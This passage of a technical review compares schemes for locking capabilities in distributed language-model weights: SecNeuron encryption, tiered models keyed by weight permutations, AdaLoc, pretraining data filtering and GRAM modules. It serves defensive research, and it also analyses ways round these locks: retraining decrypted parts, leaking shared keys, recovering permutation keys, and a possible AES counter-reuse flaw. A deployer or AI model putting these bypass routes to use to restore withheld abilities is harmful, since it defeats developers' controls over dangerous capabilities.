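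The hospital ends up with neurons 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the software firm with 3, 4, 5 and 6. A larger penalty would eventually push neuron 3 out of both selections and into the common group, which the hospital can also open, so the hospital always receives any neurons that medicine and programming share.

Each additional task can double the number of groups, so two tasks need at most four groups and five need at most 32.

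### Locking the groups

The developer encrypts each neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias with AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. Wang and colleagues' published algorithm encrypts only feed-forward neurons, so every customer apparently receives the attention heads unencrypted.

A second kind of encryption controls who can obtain the AES keys. In attribute-based encryption, the developer attaches a rule to each encrypted message and a list of attributes to each customer's personal key. The personal key decrypts the message only if its attributes satisfy the rule. The rule for medicine might be:

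Institution = Hospital AND License = True

The rule is built into the encryption, so the hospital has no separate checking program to delete. Roughly, the developer hides the message behind a secret number. At every AND, the developer splits the number into random shares, and a reader needs all of them to recover it. At every OR, each branch gets the whole number. Each attribute in a customer's personal key gives access to one share.

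The developer also mixes a different random number into each customer's personal key, so two customers can't combine the shares they recover separately. For example, an unlicensed hospital can't use "License = True" from a licensed law firm's key.

The rule for neuron 3 joins the rules for medicine and programming with an OR. The developer can change which attributes a customer needs for a task but can't change the ORs for shared neurons, because without them a permitted task would lose neurons it depends on.

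Attribute-based encryption is slow, but the developer applies it only to the short AES keys. On OPT-6.7b, an open-weight model from Meta, with five tasks, encryption took 137 seconds in total, including 0.12 seconds for the attribute-based part. The encrypted model was still 6.4 gigabytes, and the protected keys added 8.9 kilobytes. To grant the hospital another task, the developer makes a new personal key in 0.006 seconds and sends 694 bytes. Encrypting a new version of the model for each change would take another 136 seconds and require sending 6.4 gigabytes.

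The hospital's software can find its neurons by trying every key it has on every neuron, which took 167 seconds. A wrong key is easy to recognize because 16-bit weights come out with impossibly large values, and 8-bit weights spread evenly over the possible values instead of clustering as trained weights do. This test never misjudged a neuron in the experiments. If the developer sends a 513-kilobyte list of which key each neuron needs, the time falls to 45 seconds.

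### What the theorems cover

Deleting neurons 4 and 5 achieves nothing if the model can program without them. Wang and colleagues therefore require the tasks to satisfy a condition they call the task controllability principle. For each task t, there must be a set S′(t) among the neurons selected for t such that:

- S′(t) has no neuron in common with S′(u) for any other task u.
- Removing S′(t) brings the full model's score on t below the ceiling δ(t).

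This limits how many tasks a model can keep apart. If m(t) is the smallest number of neurons whose removal brings task t below its ceiling, the capacity bound is:

m(t₁) + m(t₂) + … + m(t_k) ≤ number of neurons in the model

Wang and colleagues estimate that a task depends on roughly 15% of a model's neurons. If every task needed that many, at most six tasks could be controlled in one model. Staying within this limit doesn't guarantee that a list of tasks can be controlled, because the critical sets might be small enough to fit and still overlap.

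Read strictly, the controllability principle is too weak for its purpose. In the six-neuron model, S′(medicine) could be neurons 1 and 2, and S′(programming) could be neurons 3 and 4. These sets don't overlap, and removing neurons 3 and 4 may well stop the model from programming. But the hospital has neuron 3 and lacks only neurons 4 and 5, and the principle doesn't guarantee that losing those two is enough to stop the model from programming. The fix is to require S′(programming) to exclude every neuron that permission for another task opens. Wang and colleagues evidently intend this, because their proof about collusion relies on it.

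SecNeuron's secrecy theorem uses a standard test called IND-CPA. An attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one, and tries to tell which it was. The encryption passes if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing. The theorem states that SecNeuron passes if the attribute-based encryption and the mode of AES it uses both pass.

The collusion theorem formalizes the earlier argument that the hospital and the law firm can't unlock programming by pooling their keys. Together they can decrypt every programming neuron that medicine or law also uses, but the theorem assumes that the model can't program without the rest. It therefore depends on the stricter form of the controllability principle.

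Both theorems are about the neurons that stay encrypted. They don't limit what the hospital can do with neurons 1, 2, 3 and 6.

### Results on OPT and Gemma

Wang and colleagues report in their summary that accuracy, the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly, is below 25% on locked tasks and falls by no more than 2% on permitted tasks. In the main tests behind these figures, they used two tasks at a time, such as code and health, and also counted a locked task as controlled if its accuracy fell by more than 40%.

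A harder test used five tasks: biomedical questions, company emails, code, short stories, and "math", whose dataset consists of physics problems. The table compares each copy with the full model.

| Model | Locked tasks | Accuracy on locked tasks, full model → copy | Largest loss on a permitted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | Health | Health 47.2% → 25.7% | 0.5 points (stories) |
| OPT-6.7b | Stories | Stories 55.9% → 21.9% | 1.2 points (email) |
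| OPT-6.7b | Email, code | Email 60.7% → 28.9%; code 71.7% → 25.0% | 3.7 points (math) |
| OPT-6.7b | Email, code, stories | Email 60.7% → 28.0%; code 71.7% → 24.8%; stories 55.9% → 23.5% | 3.5 points (math) |
| Gemma-2-27b | Health | Health 54.0% → 28.5% | 1.1 points (code) |
| Gemma-2-27b | Health, math | Health 54.0% → 27.0%; math 86.4% → 47.0% | 3.8 points (code) |
| Gemma-2-27b | Health, code | Health 54.0% → 27.8%; code 82.0% → 50.8% | 3.1 points (email) |
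| Gemma-2-27b | Health, email, code | Health 54.0% → 21.6%; email 63.0% → 29.4%; code 82.0% → 36.7% | 4.1 points (stories) |

Only four of the 15 locked scores are below 25%, and seven of the 25 permitted scores fell by more than 2 points. On Gemma, locked code and math scores stayed between 37% and 51%. Wang and colleagues note that they selected the same share of neurons for every task for convenience, and that a developer could select more for a sensitive task such as code. This would probably lower the locked scores, but it could also reduce the permitted scores further.

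With the code task locked, Gemma scored 51% on code when the customer had permission for email and 37% when email was locked too. This is probably because permission for email unlocks the neurons that email and code share. A hospital that bought email as an extra would then get a copy that is also better at code.

It is hard to say what 37% or 51% means in practice, because much of a program is predictable punctuation and repeated names, and Wang and colleagues don't compare their copies with a model that never learned to program. They judged that Gemma could no longer write meaningful code based on an example in which they asked it for something resembling ransomware. They also found that accuracy on a public collection of malicious code fell from 59% to 15%, which is strong evidence of damage to the copy as delivered.

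Locking a task also made its training data harder to extract. When OPT-6.7b was permitted only the story task, attempts to infer personal details from the company emails succeeded less than 5% of the time, down from about 30%. Attempts to tell whether particular scientific papers had been in the training data did no better than chance. This could matter to a developer who wants to supply one customer with a model that has learned from another customer's confidential records.

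### Combining restrictions

Losses on permitted tasks depend on how many other tasks are locked. Gemma lost nothing on stories when only health was locked, but lost 4 points when health, email and code were all locked. Vanagas and colleagues explain how restrictions that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. Suppose a model scores the right answer 1.0 higher than the runner-up, and each of two restrictions lowers that margin by 0.6. The model still answers correctly under either restriction alone, but not under both.

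Vanagas and colleagues prove that the separate losses place no limit on the combined loss, so two restrictions that each cause no loss alone could together make the model fail every question. The effect was much smaller in their experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, where combining two restrictions made the model fail three of the 92 questions that it had answered correctly under each one alone. They restricted the rank of matrices instead of deleting neurons, but the argument about margins applies to both.

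A developer using SecNeuron therefore can't test each lock separately and assume that the combinations will work. Five tasks allow 32 sets of permissions, including all and none, and ten tasks would allow 1,024. Wang and colleagues report results for six of the 32 sets for each model.

### Retraining the decrypted part

The hospital needs neurons that let the model program, but they don't have to be the developer's. It can put blank neurons in place of neurons 4 and 5 and train them on public code, or train the neurons it already has. Wang and colleagues write that recovering a locked task would require a search through 2¹²⁸ possible keys, but that search is needed only to recover the developer's own neurons. They report no attempt to fine-tune a partly decrypted model.

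Locking a single task removes about 12% of the feed-forward neurons. OPT-6.7b has 524,288 of these neurons, which hold nearly two thirds of its weights, so locking one task would remove roughly 8% of the weights. The deployer would still have most of the model, including all the attention heads and everything that the locked task shares with the permitted ones.

Short fine-tuning often defeated the password locks and trained safeguards described earlier, but those copies still contained all of their weights. A SecNeuron copy is missing some of its weights, so retraining it may well take longer. Finding out how much longer would require fine-tuning such a copy and comparing it with a model that never learned to program and was given the same training. El Feghali and colleagues did test their own lock, which also relies on a secret key, against a deployer who fine-tunes.

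Other researchers do not seem to have examined SecNeuron closely. A bibliographic record from August 2025 lists only the original preprint, and no later version or published reply appears to exist. El Feghali and colleagues discuss password locks, adapters and modular models in their review of related work, but not SecNeuron.

### How separable tasks are

SecNeuron works best if programming depends mainly on neurons that medicine doesn't use. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether tasks depend on different neurons in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*. They studied two sizes of Llama 2 and one version of Baichuan 2, a Chinese open-weight model, on four language tasks: identifying names, marking phrases, judging sentiment, and answering common-sense questions.

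Their method, NeuronLLM, scores each neuron by its estimated effect on the probability of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, rather than by how active it is. It repeats this with the options in three different orders so that a lucky guess counts for less. To damage a task, Li and colleagues set the neurons that raise this probability ("good" neurons) to zero and doubled the output of those that lower it ("bad" neurons). They changed 100 neurons in total, which is 0.03% of the feed-forward neurons in the 7-billion-parameter models.

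They also found that some neurons appeared in the sets for more than one task. The next table shows how far accuracy fell, relative to its original level and averaged over the four tasks, when they changed 100 of these neurons instead.

| Model | 100 neurons chosen for each task | 100 common neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 38.5% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 54.2% | 53.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.0% | 14.5% |

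The tasks are partly separable, because once Li and colleagues excluded the common neurons, the remaining ones mainly affected their own task. But on Baichuan, the common neurons did almost as much damage as neurons chosen for the particular task. SecNeuron has to give such neurons to every customer whose permitted task needs them, and they would be a good starting point for retraining. Medicine and programming may share less than these four tasks, which all involve multiple-choice questions about short texts. The larger model also showed more separation, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that SecNeuron works better on models with more neurons.

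The experiments also cast doubt on activation as a measure of importance. When Li and colleagues changed the 100 most active neurons, average accuracy changed by less than 1% or moved in the wrong direction. SecNeuron's score also starts from activation, although it adds the penalty and selects hundreds of times as many neurons. SecNeuron may lock many neurons that programming hardly needs and leave some important ones unlocked. Wang and colleagues say that a developer can substitute a better measure without changing the encryption, and NeuronLLM's measure looks worth trying.

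A neuron can be very active on programming text because it suppresses the right answer. Locking such a "bad" neuron would help the hospital use the model for programming. A neuron can also help one task and hurt another. Li and colleagues doubled good neurons and silenced bad ones, without any training, and raised accuracy by an average of 9% to 23% relative to its original level. The hospital could edit its decrypted neurons in the same way, so a test of elicited performance should include such edits.

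### Permissions that can't be taken back

The 694-byte update can add a task to the hospital's copy, but it can't remove one if the hospital wants to keep it. Wang and colleagues give the example of limiting what a model can do when children use it. The limit works because the adult running the copy wants it and will let the software delete the neurons again.

A hospital that once had permission for programming doesn't need to save its unlocked copy, because it can unlock programming again with the AES keys. The encrypted file on its disk never changes, so the old keys will always open it. The developer can keep programming locked in a new version of the model only by encrypting that version with new keys, since the hospital still has the old ones.

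AES keys are also easy to pass on. Attribute-based encryption prevents two customers from combining their personal keys, but every customer who satisfies a rule recovers the same AES key. With five tasks, permission for programming opens at most 17 groups, the 16 that involve programming and the common one. At 16 bytes each, the keys total at most 272 bytes. If one employee of the software firm published them, anyone with the encrypted file could use the model for programming. The developer couldn't trace the leak from the keys, because every customer with permission for programming has the same ones.

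Wang and colleagues acknowledge that customers who together have permission for every task could recover the original model, and suggest keeping the keys and decrypted neurons inside a trusted execution environment.

### Key length and counters

The key length in the published algorithms needs checking before anyone relies on the encryption. The algorithms generate a "64-bit AES key", but the security claim is based on 2¹²⁸ possible keys. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Dworkin, Sonmez Turan and Mouha, 2023) specifies keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, so AES has no 64-bit version.

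This is probably a misprint, since standard AES software rejects a 64-bit key. But if the program generates 64 secret bits and pads them to 128, an attacker has only 2⁶⁴ keys to try. Trying them all at a trillion keys per second would take about seven months, compared with about 10¹⁹ years for 2¹²⁸ keys.

The second problem would be more serious, and concerns the way SecNeuron applies AES. In counter mode, AES turns a key and a counter into 16 bytes that look random, called keystream, and the program combines these with 16 bytes of data. It then adds one to the counter and continues with the next 16 bytes. If two pieces of data use the same key and the same counter, they get the same keystream, and anyone who combines the two encrypted pieces can cancel it out:

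(A ⊕ keystream) ⊕ (B ⊕ keystream) = A ⊕ B

Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. To prevent this, Housley's *RFC 3686*, a standard for using counter mode on the internet, forbids using the same combination of key and starting value more than once.

SecNeuron's algorithm starts the counter at the neuron's own number, so each neuron has a different starting value, but the values that follow overlap. A neuron in OPT-6.7b has 4,096 incoming weights, which take up 256 blocks of 16 bytes if each weight is one byte. Neuron 10 uses counters 10 to 265, and neuron 11 uses counters 11 to 266. If the two are in the same group, they have the same key and share 255 of their 256 keystream blocks.

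The secrecy theorem would not hold in that case, because counter mode is secure only if counters never repeat under one key. An attacker without the key would learn which bits differ between the weights of different neurons. Trained weights also follow a recognizable pattern, as SecNeuron's test for wrong keys shows, so comparing many overlapping neurons would probably reveal much about the weights themselves.

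Wang and colleagues' program may avoid this, because some software treats the number it receives as a prefix and counts blocks separately. Either way, the developer can easily prevent it by putting the neuron's number in the first half of the 128-bit counter and counting blocks in the second half, so that no two neurons use the same value. The incoming and outgoing weights of one neuron also need to share a single count instead of each starting a new one.

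### Encryption that weakens later

Even if SecNeuron is implemented correctly, its encryption has to stay secure for as long as the model is worth protecting, because the developer can't re-encrypt a file that the hospital already has. The attribute-based encryption uses pairings, a type of calculation on elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer or an advance in mathematics could break it. Anyone who broke it would obtain all the AES keys and therefore the complete model.

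The developer can reduce this risk by sending each customer fewer keys. SecNeuron gives every customer the protected keys for all tasks, even tasks the customer may not use. A developer who deals with each customer directly could skip attribute-based encryption and send the hospital only its own AES keys over a secure connection. If the hospital has permission for one of five tasks, its AES keys take up 272 bytes, less than the 694 bytes of a personal key. Attribute-based encryption is more useful when customers download the file from a public site, or when one authority issues attributes that work for many models.

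Alternatively, the developer could leave the locked neurons out of the file and send them only if the hospital buys the task. The hospital would have nothing to decrypt until then, but the later download for one task on OPT-6.7b would be roughly half a gigabyte instead of 694 bytes.

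## Tiered Language Models: a secret rearrangement of the weights

With Tiered Language Models, which El Feghali and colleagues proposed in June 2026, every recipient gets the same complete, unencrypted weights, whereas a SecNeuron copy is missing some of its neurons until the deployer obtains the key to them. The developer keeps secret only a second way of arranging the weights. A short key lists pairs of components to swap, about 5% of the weights in all, and the rearranged model has abilities it lacks in its original order.

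In the hospital example, the hospital and the software firm would both receive a file that answers medical questions as delivered, but only the firm would get the key that turns on its ability to program.

### How a swap changes the model

The key swaps neurons with neurons and attention heads with attention heads, always between different layers. Each neuron moves with its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. The swaps change the positions of all these numbers but not their values.

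Suppose a model carries a single number, x, through two layers. Each layer has one neuron and adds that neuron's output to the number it receives. The function f returns the larger of its input and zero.

- Neuron A outputs f(x − 3).
- Neuron B outputs 2 × f(x).

With an input of 2, the two possible orders give different results:

| Arrangement | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public: A, then B | 2 + f(2 − 3) = 2 | 2 + 2 × f(2) = 6 |
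| Keyed: B, then A | 2 + 2 × f(2) = 6 | 6 + f(6 − 3) = 9 |

According to *TLM-70M*, McGill-NLP's published description of one of its models, applying the key a second time restores the original arrangement exactly. Applying a key with 2 head swaps and 878 neuron swaps to a model with 180 million parameters took about a millisecond on an H100 processor.

Swapping parts of an ordinary model only damages it, because its layers were trained to work together in their original arrangement. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly rearranged 5% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. A developer therefore can't add a key to a finished model and has to train both arrangements from the start.

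### Training both arrangements

In the first stage, the developer pretrains the model on public text in both arrangements. L_public and L_keyed are their losses, meaning the average of −ln(probability of the real next token). The two groups of weights follow different gradients:

- Swappable weights: the gradient of L_keyed
- All other weights: the gradient of ½ L_public + ½ L_keyed

The public arrangement uses the swappable weights in its calculations, but training doesn't use L_public to update them. Training can lower L_public only by adjusting the other 95% of the weights, so the public arrangement comes to depend mainly on those. The developer can later change the swappable weights without doing much harm to the public model.

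In the second stage, the developer freezes the other 95% and trains only the swappable weights, S, on private data such as program code. The loss is:

L(S) = L_private(S) + β × KL(P₀ ‖ P_S)

L_private(S) is the keyed arrangement's loss on the private data, and lowering it teaches the model the private ability. The second term protects the public model, which still contains the same weights in their original places. P₀ is the public arrangement's prediction for the next token of some public text before this stage began, and P_S is its prediction now. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second has moved from the first:

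KL(P₀ ‖ P_S) = sum over all tokens t of P₀(t) × ln(P₀(t) / P_S(t))

If the public model's probabilities for two possible tokens change from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.022. If they don't change, it is zero. β (beta) sets how much the divergence counts, and El Feghali and colleagues used 0.1. A smaller β let the keyed arrangement learn the private data better but allowed more drift from what the model had learned before. In most runs they also added a small penalty on the size of the swappable weights.

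Unlike with SecNeuron, the developer doesn't have to work out which neurons programming depends on, because training puts the ability in weights the developer has already chosen. But the developer still has to filter the pretraining data so that the public text contains little of the private subject. If it included a lot of code, both arrangements would learn to program and the hospital wouldn't need a key. The public model may lose some related abilities because of this filtering.

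### Spanish, instructions and invented biographies

El Feghali and colleagues pretrained two models, with 180 million and 650 million parameters, on English web text. They couldn't test sensitive abilities in models this small, so they used three harmless ones as stand-ins.

| Private ability | Model | Private training data | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 650M | 4 billion tokens of web text | Loss on Spanish fell steadily | No improvement |
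| Following instructions | 650M | Alpaca | Win rate above 85% | Win rate about 15% |
| Facts about 400 invented people | 180M | 9,600 short biographies | Recalled all | Recalled none |

In the Spanish experiment, both arrangements retained their English ability. Given the prompt "La capital de España es" ("The capital of Spain is"), the keyed arrangement wrote in good Spanish that the capital was one of the cities of the province of Madrid, while the public one repeated fragments of the prompt. A test with Portuguese gave similar results.

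The keyed arrangement's win rate for following instructions rose from about 50% to over 85% within 500 training steps, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15%. The two rates add up to roughly 100%, so the judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was apparently comparing the two arrangements with each other. If so, the win rates show a large difference between the arrangements but don't measure how well either one follows instructions.

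The biographies give the clearest result. Each invented person has an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and the training data presents these four facts in all 24 possible orders. In the test, the model receives three of the facts and must reproduce the fourth exactly.

### More than one key

A developer can also prepare several keys for one model. El Feghali and colleagues trained a 180M-parameter model with three keys, each covering a different 5% of the weights, and taught it German, then Turkish, then Spanish. The second access level uses the first two keys and the third uses all three, so each level includes the abilities of those below it. Training on each new language required an extra penalty for changing the model's behavior in the earlier ones.

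The model learned all three languages without forgetting the earlier ones. The public arrangement's loss on English varied by less than 0.005 throughout. By comparison, the 650M model's loss on English was 0.34 lower than the 180M model's.

Ranked tiers suit security clearances better than they suit customers such as the hospital, a law firm and a software firm. The law firm wants one ability and the software firm wants another, neither wants both, and neither ability ranks above the other. The developer could presumably train a separate arrangement of the weights for each ability, and a customer with both keys could switch between them, but nobody has reported testing this. Each key also sets aside another 5% of the weights.

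### What the key costs

El Feghali and colleagues trained the main models by running both arrangements at every step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining. They then trained other 180M models that used the keyed arrangement only once every f steps, which adds about 100/f percent. At f = 20, the extra compute was 5%, and the keyed arrangement did almost as well on public text as it did when used at every step. After training on Spanish, the models did about equally well in Spanish regardless of f.

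The public arrangement also took about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. If the two overheads multiply, training would take about 11% more computing (1.05 × 1.06 ≈ 1.11), which would add $11 million to a $100 million pretraining run.

The key is small because it contains only positions. El Feghali and colleagues estimate that its most compact encoding takes 5.85 KiB for the 180M model and 266 KiB for a model with 100 billion parameters. They compared the key with an adapter that has 1% as many weights as the model and learned Spanish about as well as the keyed arrangement did. The adapter takes 3 MiB for the 180M model and would take 1.9 GiB at 100 billion parameters.

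El Feghali and colleagues argue against giving the adapter only to authorized customers because hosts find it harder to serve many adapters efficiently, and because hiding weights goes against open science and prevents outside research on the private abilities. Toh and Jain also count reproducible research and independent auditing among the benefits of open weights. But researchers without the key can't study a tiered model's private abilities very well either, because they have the weights but don't know how to rearrange them.

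The adapter looks better for a developer who mainly wants to control the hospital's copy. The hospital would have nothing to search for in its file, and the developer could train the adapter for a finished model without extra pretraining. The permutation key is more attractive to a developer who wants to publish one file for everyone and later grant access with a very small download.

### Attacks on the lock

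El Feghali and colleagues tested three attacks on models with full white-box access.

In the first, the attacker has half of the invented biographies and fine-tunes the public arrangement on them to try to recover the other half. Fine-tuning on a few examples defeated the password locks in this way. The attack was run on three models: an ordinary one, a tiered one that had not been trained on the biographies, and a tiered one whose keyed arrangement could recall all 400. All three memorized the first half within a few passes over the data, but none recalled anything from the second half, even after 100 passes.

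The third model already held the first half of the facts in its keyed arrangement, yet it memorized them at about the same rate as models that had never seen them. The hidden knowledge therefore gave the attacker no noticeable head start compared with a never-trained model.

In the second attack, the attacker applies a random portion of the key. Portions ranged from 5% upward, and recall was averaged over 100 tries at each size. It stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply.

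An attacker who could tell when each swap was right could build up the key one piece at a time. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 settings, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. The flat recall curve suggests that an attacker gets no such feedback, but a more sensitive measure, such as the model's loss or a probe like the one Vanagas and colleagues use, might show gradual progress.

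In the third attack, the attacker tries to find the swappable weights. After private training, neurons in the key tend to have smaller weights than other neurons, so the attacker picks the components with the smallest weights in each layer. The attacker knew exactly how many components to pick, so the F1 score of about 54% means that about 54% of the picks belonged to the key. Random picks would have been right roughly 5% of the time. On the model with three keys, the best overall F1 score was 41%.

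An attacker who knows which components belong to the key still needs to know how they are paired. Ten components can form 945 different sets of five pairs, and a real key involves well over a thousand components. But a partial list would greatly narrow the search, and El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack could use one this way. The attacks they say they didn't test include structured searches for the key and analysis of the model's internal activity, and they offer no cryptographic proof of security. Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim argue in another paper titled *Position* that locks based on hidden triggers should count as insecure until systematic tests show otherwise, and the same caution seems reasonable for Tiered Language Models.

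The largest tiered model has 650 million parameters, and larger ones might leak in ways that small ones don't. Tse and colleagues noted in November 2026 that schemes for encrypting a model's parameters had not yet been shown to work at frontier scale either.

### Extracting a fact and relearning a skill

The biographies are a favorable test for the lock. The salaries are whole-dollar amounts between $25,000 and $425,000, and no two people share a salary, profession or hobby. Having the first half of the biographies doesn't help an attacker with the second half, and the attacker can't look up the answers because the people are fictional. The answers can come only from the hidden arrangement, so the test measures only extraction.

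A test that requires exact answers could also miss a weak trace of the facts. Running Proud and Fram's Yes-or-No test on the public arrangement would be stricter.

Skills are different because an attacker can teach them to the public model without the key. Someone who wants it to write Spanish can download Spanish text and train the model on it. El Feghali and colleagues did not try this attack, but another of their experiments suggests how well it would work. They fine-tuned an ordinary 180M-parameter model on 2 billion tokens of Spanish, and it ended with about the same loss as the keyed arrangement did after training on the same data. Training the keyed arrangement took about two and a half hours on eight H100 processors, which would cost about $60 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour.

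The hospital could do the same with public code. The key saves its holder the cost of this training, which would be much greater for a large model that programs well than for a small model learning Spanish. If the developer's private data is better than anything the hospital can download, the hospital's version will also be worse. The lock therefore protects confidential records, licensed data and unpublished results better than it protects a skill with many public examples.

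A test of whether the lock adds any protection for skills would involve training two public arrangements on Spanish, one from a model that already knows Spanish under its key and one from a model that doesn't. If both learned Spanish at the same speed, as they did with the biographies, the hospital's copy would be about as hard to retrain as a model that had never learned the skill. That would be a good result, since trained safeguards have generally fallen well short of it.

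A developer might also try to make the retraining itself harder. Choi's *Secret Coordinates* studies keys that rewrite a model's weights without changing what it computes, so that certain edits become harder for anyone without the key. The proof covers only one kind of edit in a two-layer linear model, so it doesn't show that this method would stop a hospital from fine-tuning a language model.

### When an authorized user leaks the key

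Like SecNeuron's AES keys, the permutation key is the same for every customer with the same permission. If one customer leaks the key, anyone who has it can unlock programming in any copy of the file, and the developer can't trace the leak or cancel the key. The hospital would need no training data and almost no computing to use it. McGill-NLP publishes the key for its 70M model next to the weights, which is sensible for a research model and shows how little someone would have to distribute to leak a key.

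Replacing the key is harder than with SecNeuron, where the developer can encrypt the next version with new keys, because a new permutation key normally requires pretraining a new model. The developer could perhaps pretrain with several keys and hold some in reserve, but a reserve key would protect only later releases.

Having 85% of a key is almost useless, but that offers little protection against leaks, because a person who leaks a small file will usually leak all of it. An adapter would be only slightly safer, because someone willing to publish a 266 KiB key could probably publish a 1.9 GiB adapter too.

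### A key that carries the updates

AdaLoc, an earlier scheme described in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), also puts a small part of the weights under a key, but it is meant to keep a model locked while its owner continues to improve it. The owner selects the 5% of neurons with the largest total weights in each layer, stores their values as the key, and sets them to zero in the distributed file, which makes the whole model useless without the key.

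The owner makes every later improvement by retraining only those 5%, so each update is a new key and the rest of the file never changes. This avoids a weakness of three older schemes, in which fine-tuning a locked model for a new task also unlocked it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, models updated under the older schemes were 76% to 87% accurate without the key. AdaLoc's accuracy was 88.9% with the key and 1.0% without it, which is no better than guessing.

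AdaLoc needs no special pretraining, so an owner can apply it to an existing model. But its key contains the missing weights. For a model with 180 million parameters, 5% of the weights at two bytes each would take up about 18 megabytes, roughly 3,000 times the size of the permutation key. However, an attacker can't recover these weights by searching for the right order, because their values aren't in the file.

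Wang and colleagues tested AdaLoc on models, such as ResNet and BERT, that sort images or short texts into categories. They did not test models that generate text, and caution that the important weights in those models may be more spread out. Even among text classifiers, confining updates to the key sometimes reduced accuracy. One model reached 66.2% accuracy on a set of social media posts when only the key could change, compared with 74.5% when all its weights could.

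They also let an attacker fine-tune locked image models on up to 20% of the original dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the attacker reached at most 28.3% accuracy, against 92.6% with the key. This probably understates what an attacker could do, because a simple classifier trained from scratch on 20% of that set, or 12,000 pictures, should do far better without using the locked model at all.

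For the hospital, AdaLoc would be all-or-nothing, because the key restores every ability at once. It is designed for cases where the model file is stolen. The AdaLoc paper suggests keeping the key in a trusted execution environment, and leaves key revocation and resistance to collusion to future work.

AdaLoc's method of updating could also be used with Tiered Language Models. Because the second stage of training changes only the swappable weights, a developer could improve the programming ability that the firm's key unlocks by sending out new values for those weights, which make up 5% of the file. The firm's old key would still work, and so would any leaked copy of it.

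## GRAM: separate modules that can be left out of the copy

A developer can keep programming ability out of the hospital's copy by removing program code from the training data before training starts. This is data filtering, the method behind the never-trained reference models discussed earlier. But a filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so the hospital, the law firm and the software firm would each need a model trained from scratch. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published a cheaper alternative, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). It gathers most of what the model learns about each restricted subject into a small module, which the developer can leave out of the copy.

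### How well data filtering holds up

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training data by discarding every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the removed subject, they did no better than chance in a test that had them rate each possible answer separately.

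O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those added safeguards but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. Further training that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text reduced this problem, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant document. Filtering also seems to do little about tendencies that need no special knowledge, such as writing abusive text. Programming needs a lot of precise knowledge, so filtering should work better on it.

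Even so, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text is the real obstacle, since the dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker who wanted to restore programming ability would have little trouble finding suitable text.

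Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiments on models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They left virus proteins out of the training data, which made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but even with 3 billion parameters it took only $47 to $79 of computing, by a rough estimate less than half a percent of the computing used to pretrain the model. The finding matters beyond biology because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

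A filter can also be more precise than a blocklist. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology, and compared discarding whole documents with hiding individual medical tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, hiding tokens harmed biology less. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model that had used one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

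### How GRAM sorts what the model learns

In ordinary training, every text can adjust every weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to choose which weights each text may adjust, so that a developer can decide where in the model a subject ends up. GRAM applies this idea to the feed-forward part of each layer, which it divides into a large core block and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. The output of the feed-forward part is a sum:

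output = m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N E_N(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the feed-forward part, E₁ is the core block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its block runs and 0 if it doesn't. The core always runs, so m₁ is always 1. Because the blocks' outputs are added together, the developer can delete a module and the rest of the model still works.

Labels on the training data determine which modules run and which weights learn. Two probabilities loosen this rule:

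- p_as ("auxiliary spread") is the chance that the core also learns from a batch of restricted text.
- p_cr ("core robustness") is the chance that a randomly chosen module joins in on a batch of general text.

In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues used four modules and set p_as to 0.5 and p_cr to 0.2. A batch of virology papers then goes through training as follows:

1. The core and the virology module run together and predict each next token. The other three modules stay off.
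2. The training program computes a gradient from their errors.
3. The program updates the virology module. It also updates the core with a probability of one half, and otherwise leaves the core unchanged.

The core runs and learns on every batch of general web text. In four batches out of five, it runs alone. In the fifth, one of the four modules also runs and learns from the text, which trains the core to work with or without modules.

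The attention heads and all other shared weights follow the same rule as the core block. The core therefore learns from about half of the virology batches, so a copy without the virology module is not quite equivalent to a model never trained on virology. Presumably the core learns little virology because the module, which learns from every virology batch, already supplies most of the information needed for the predictions.

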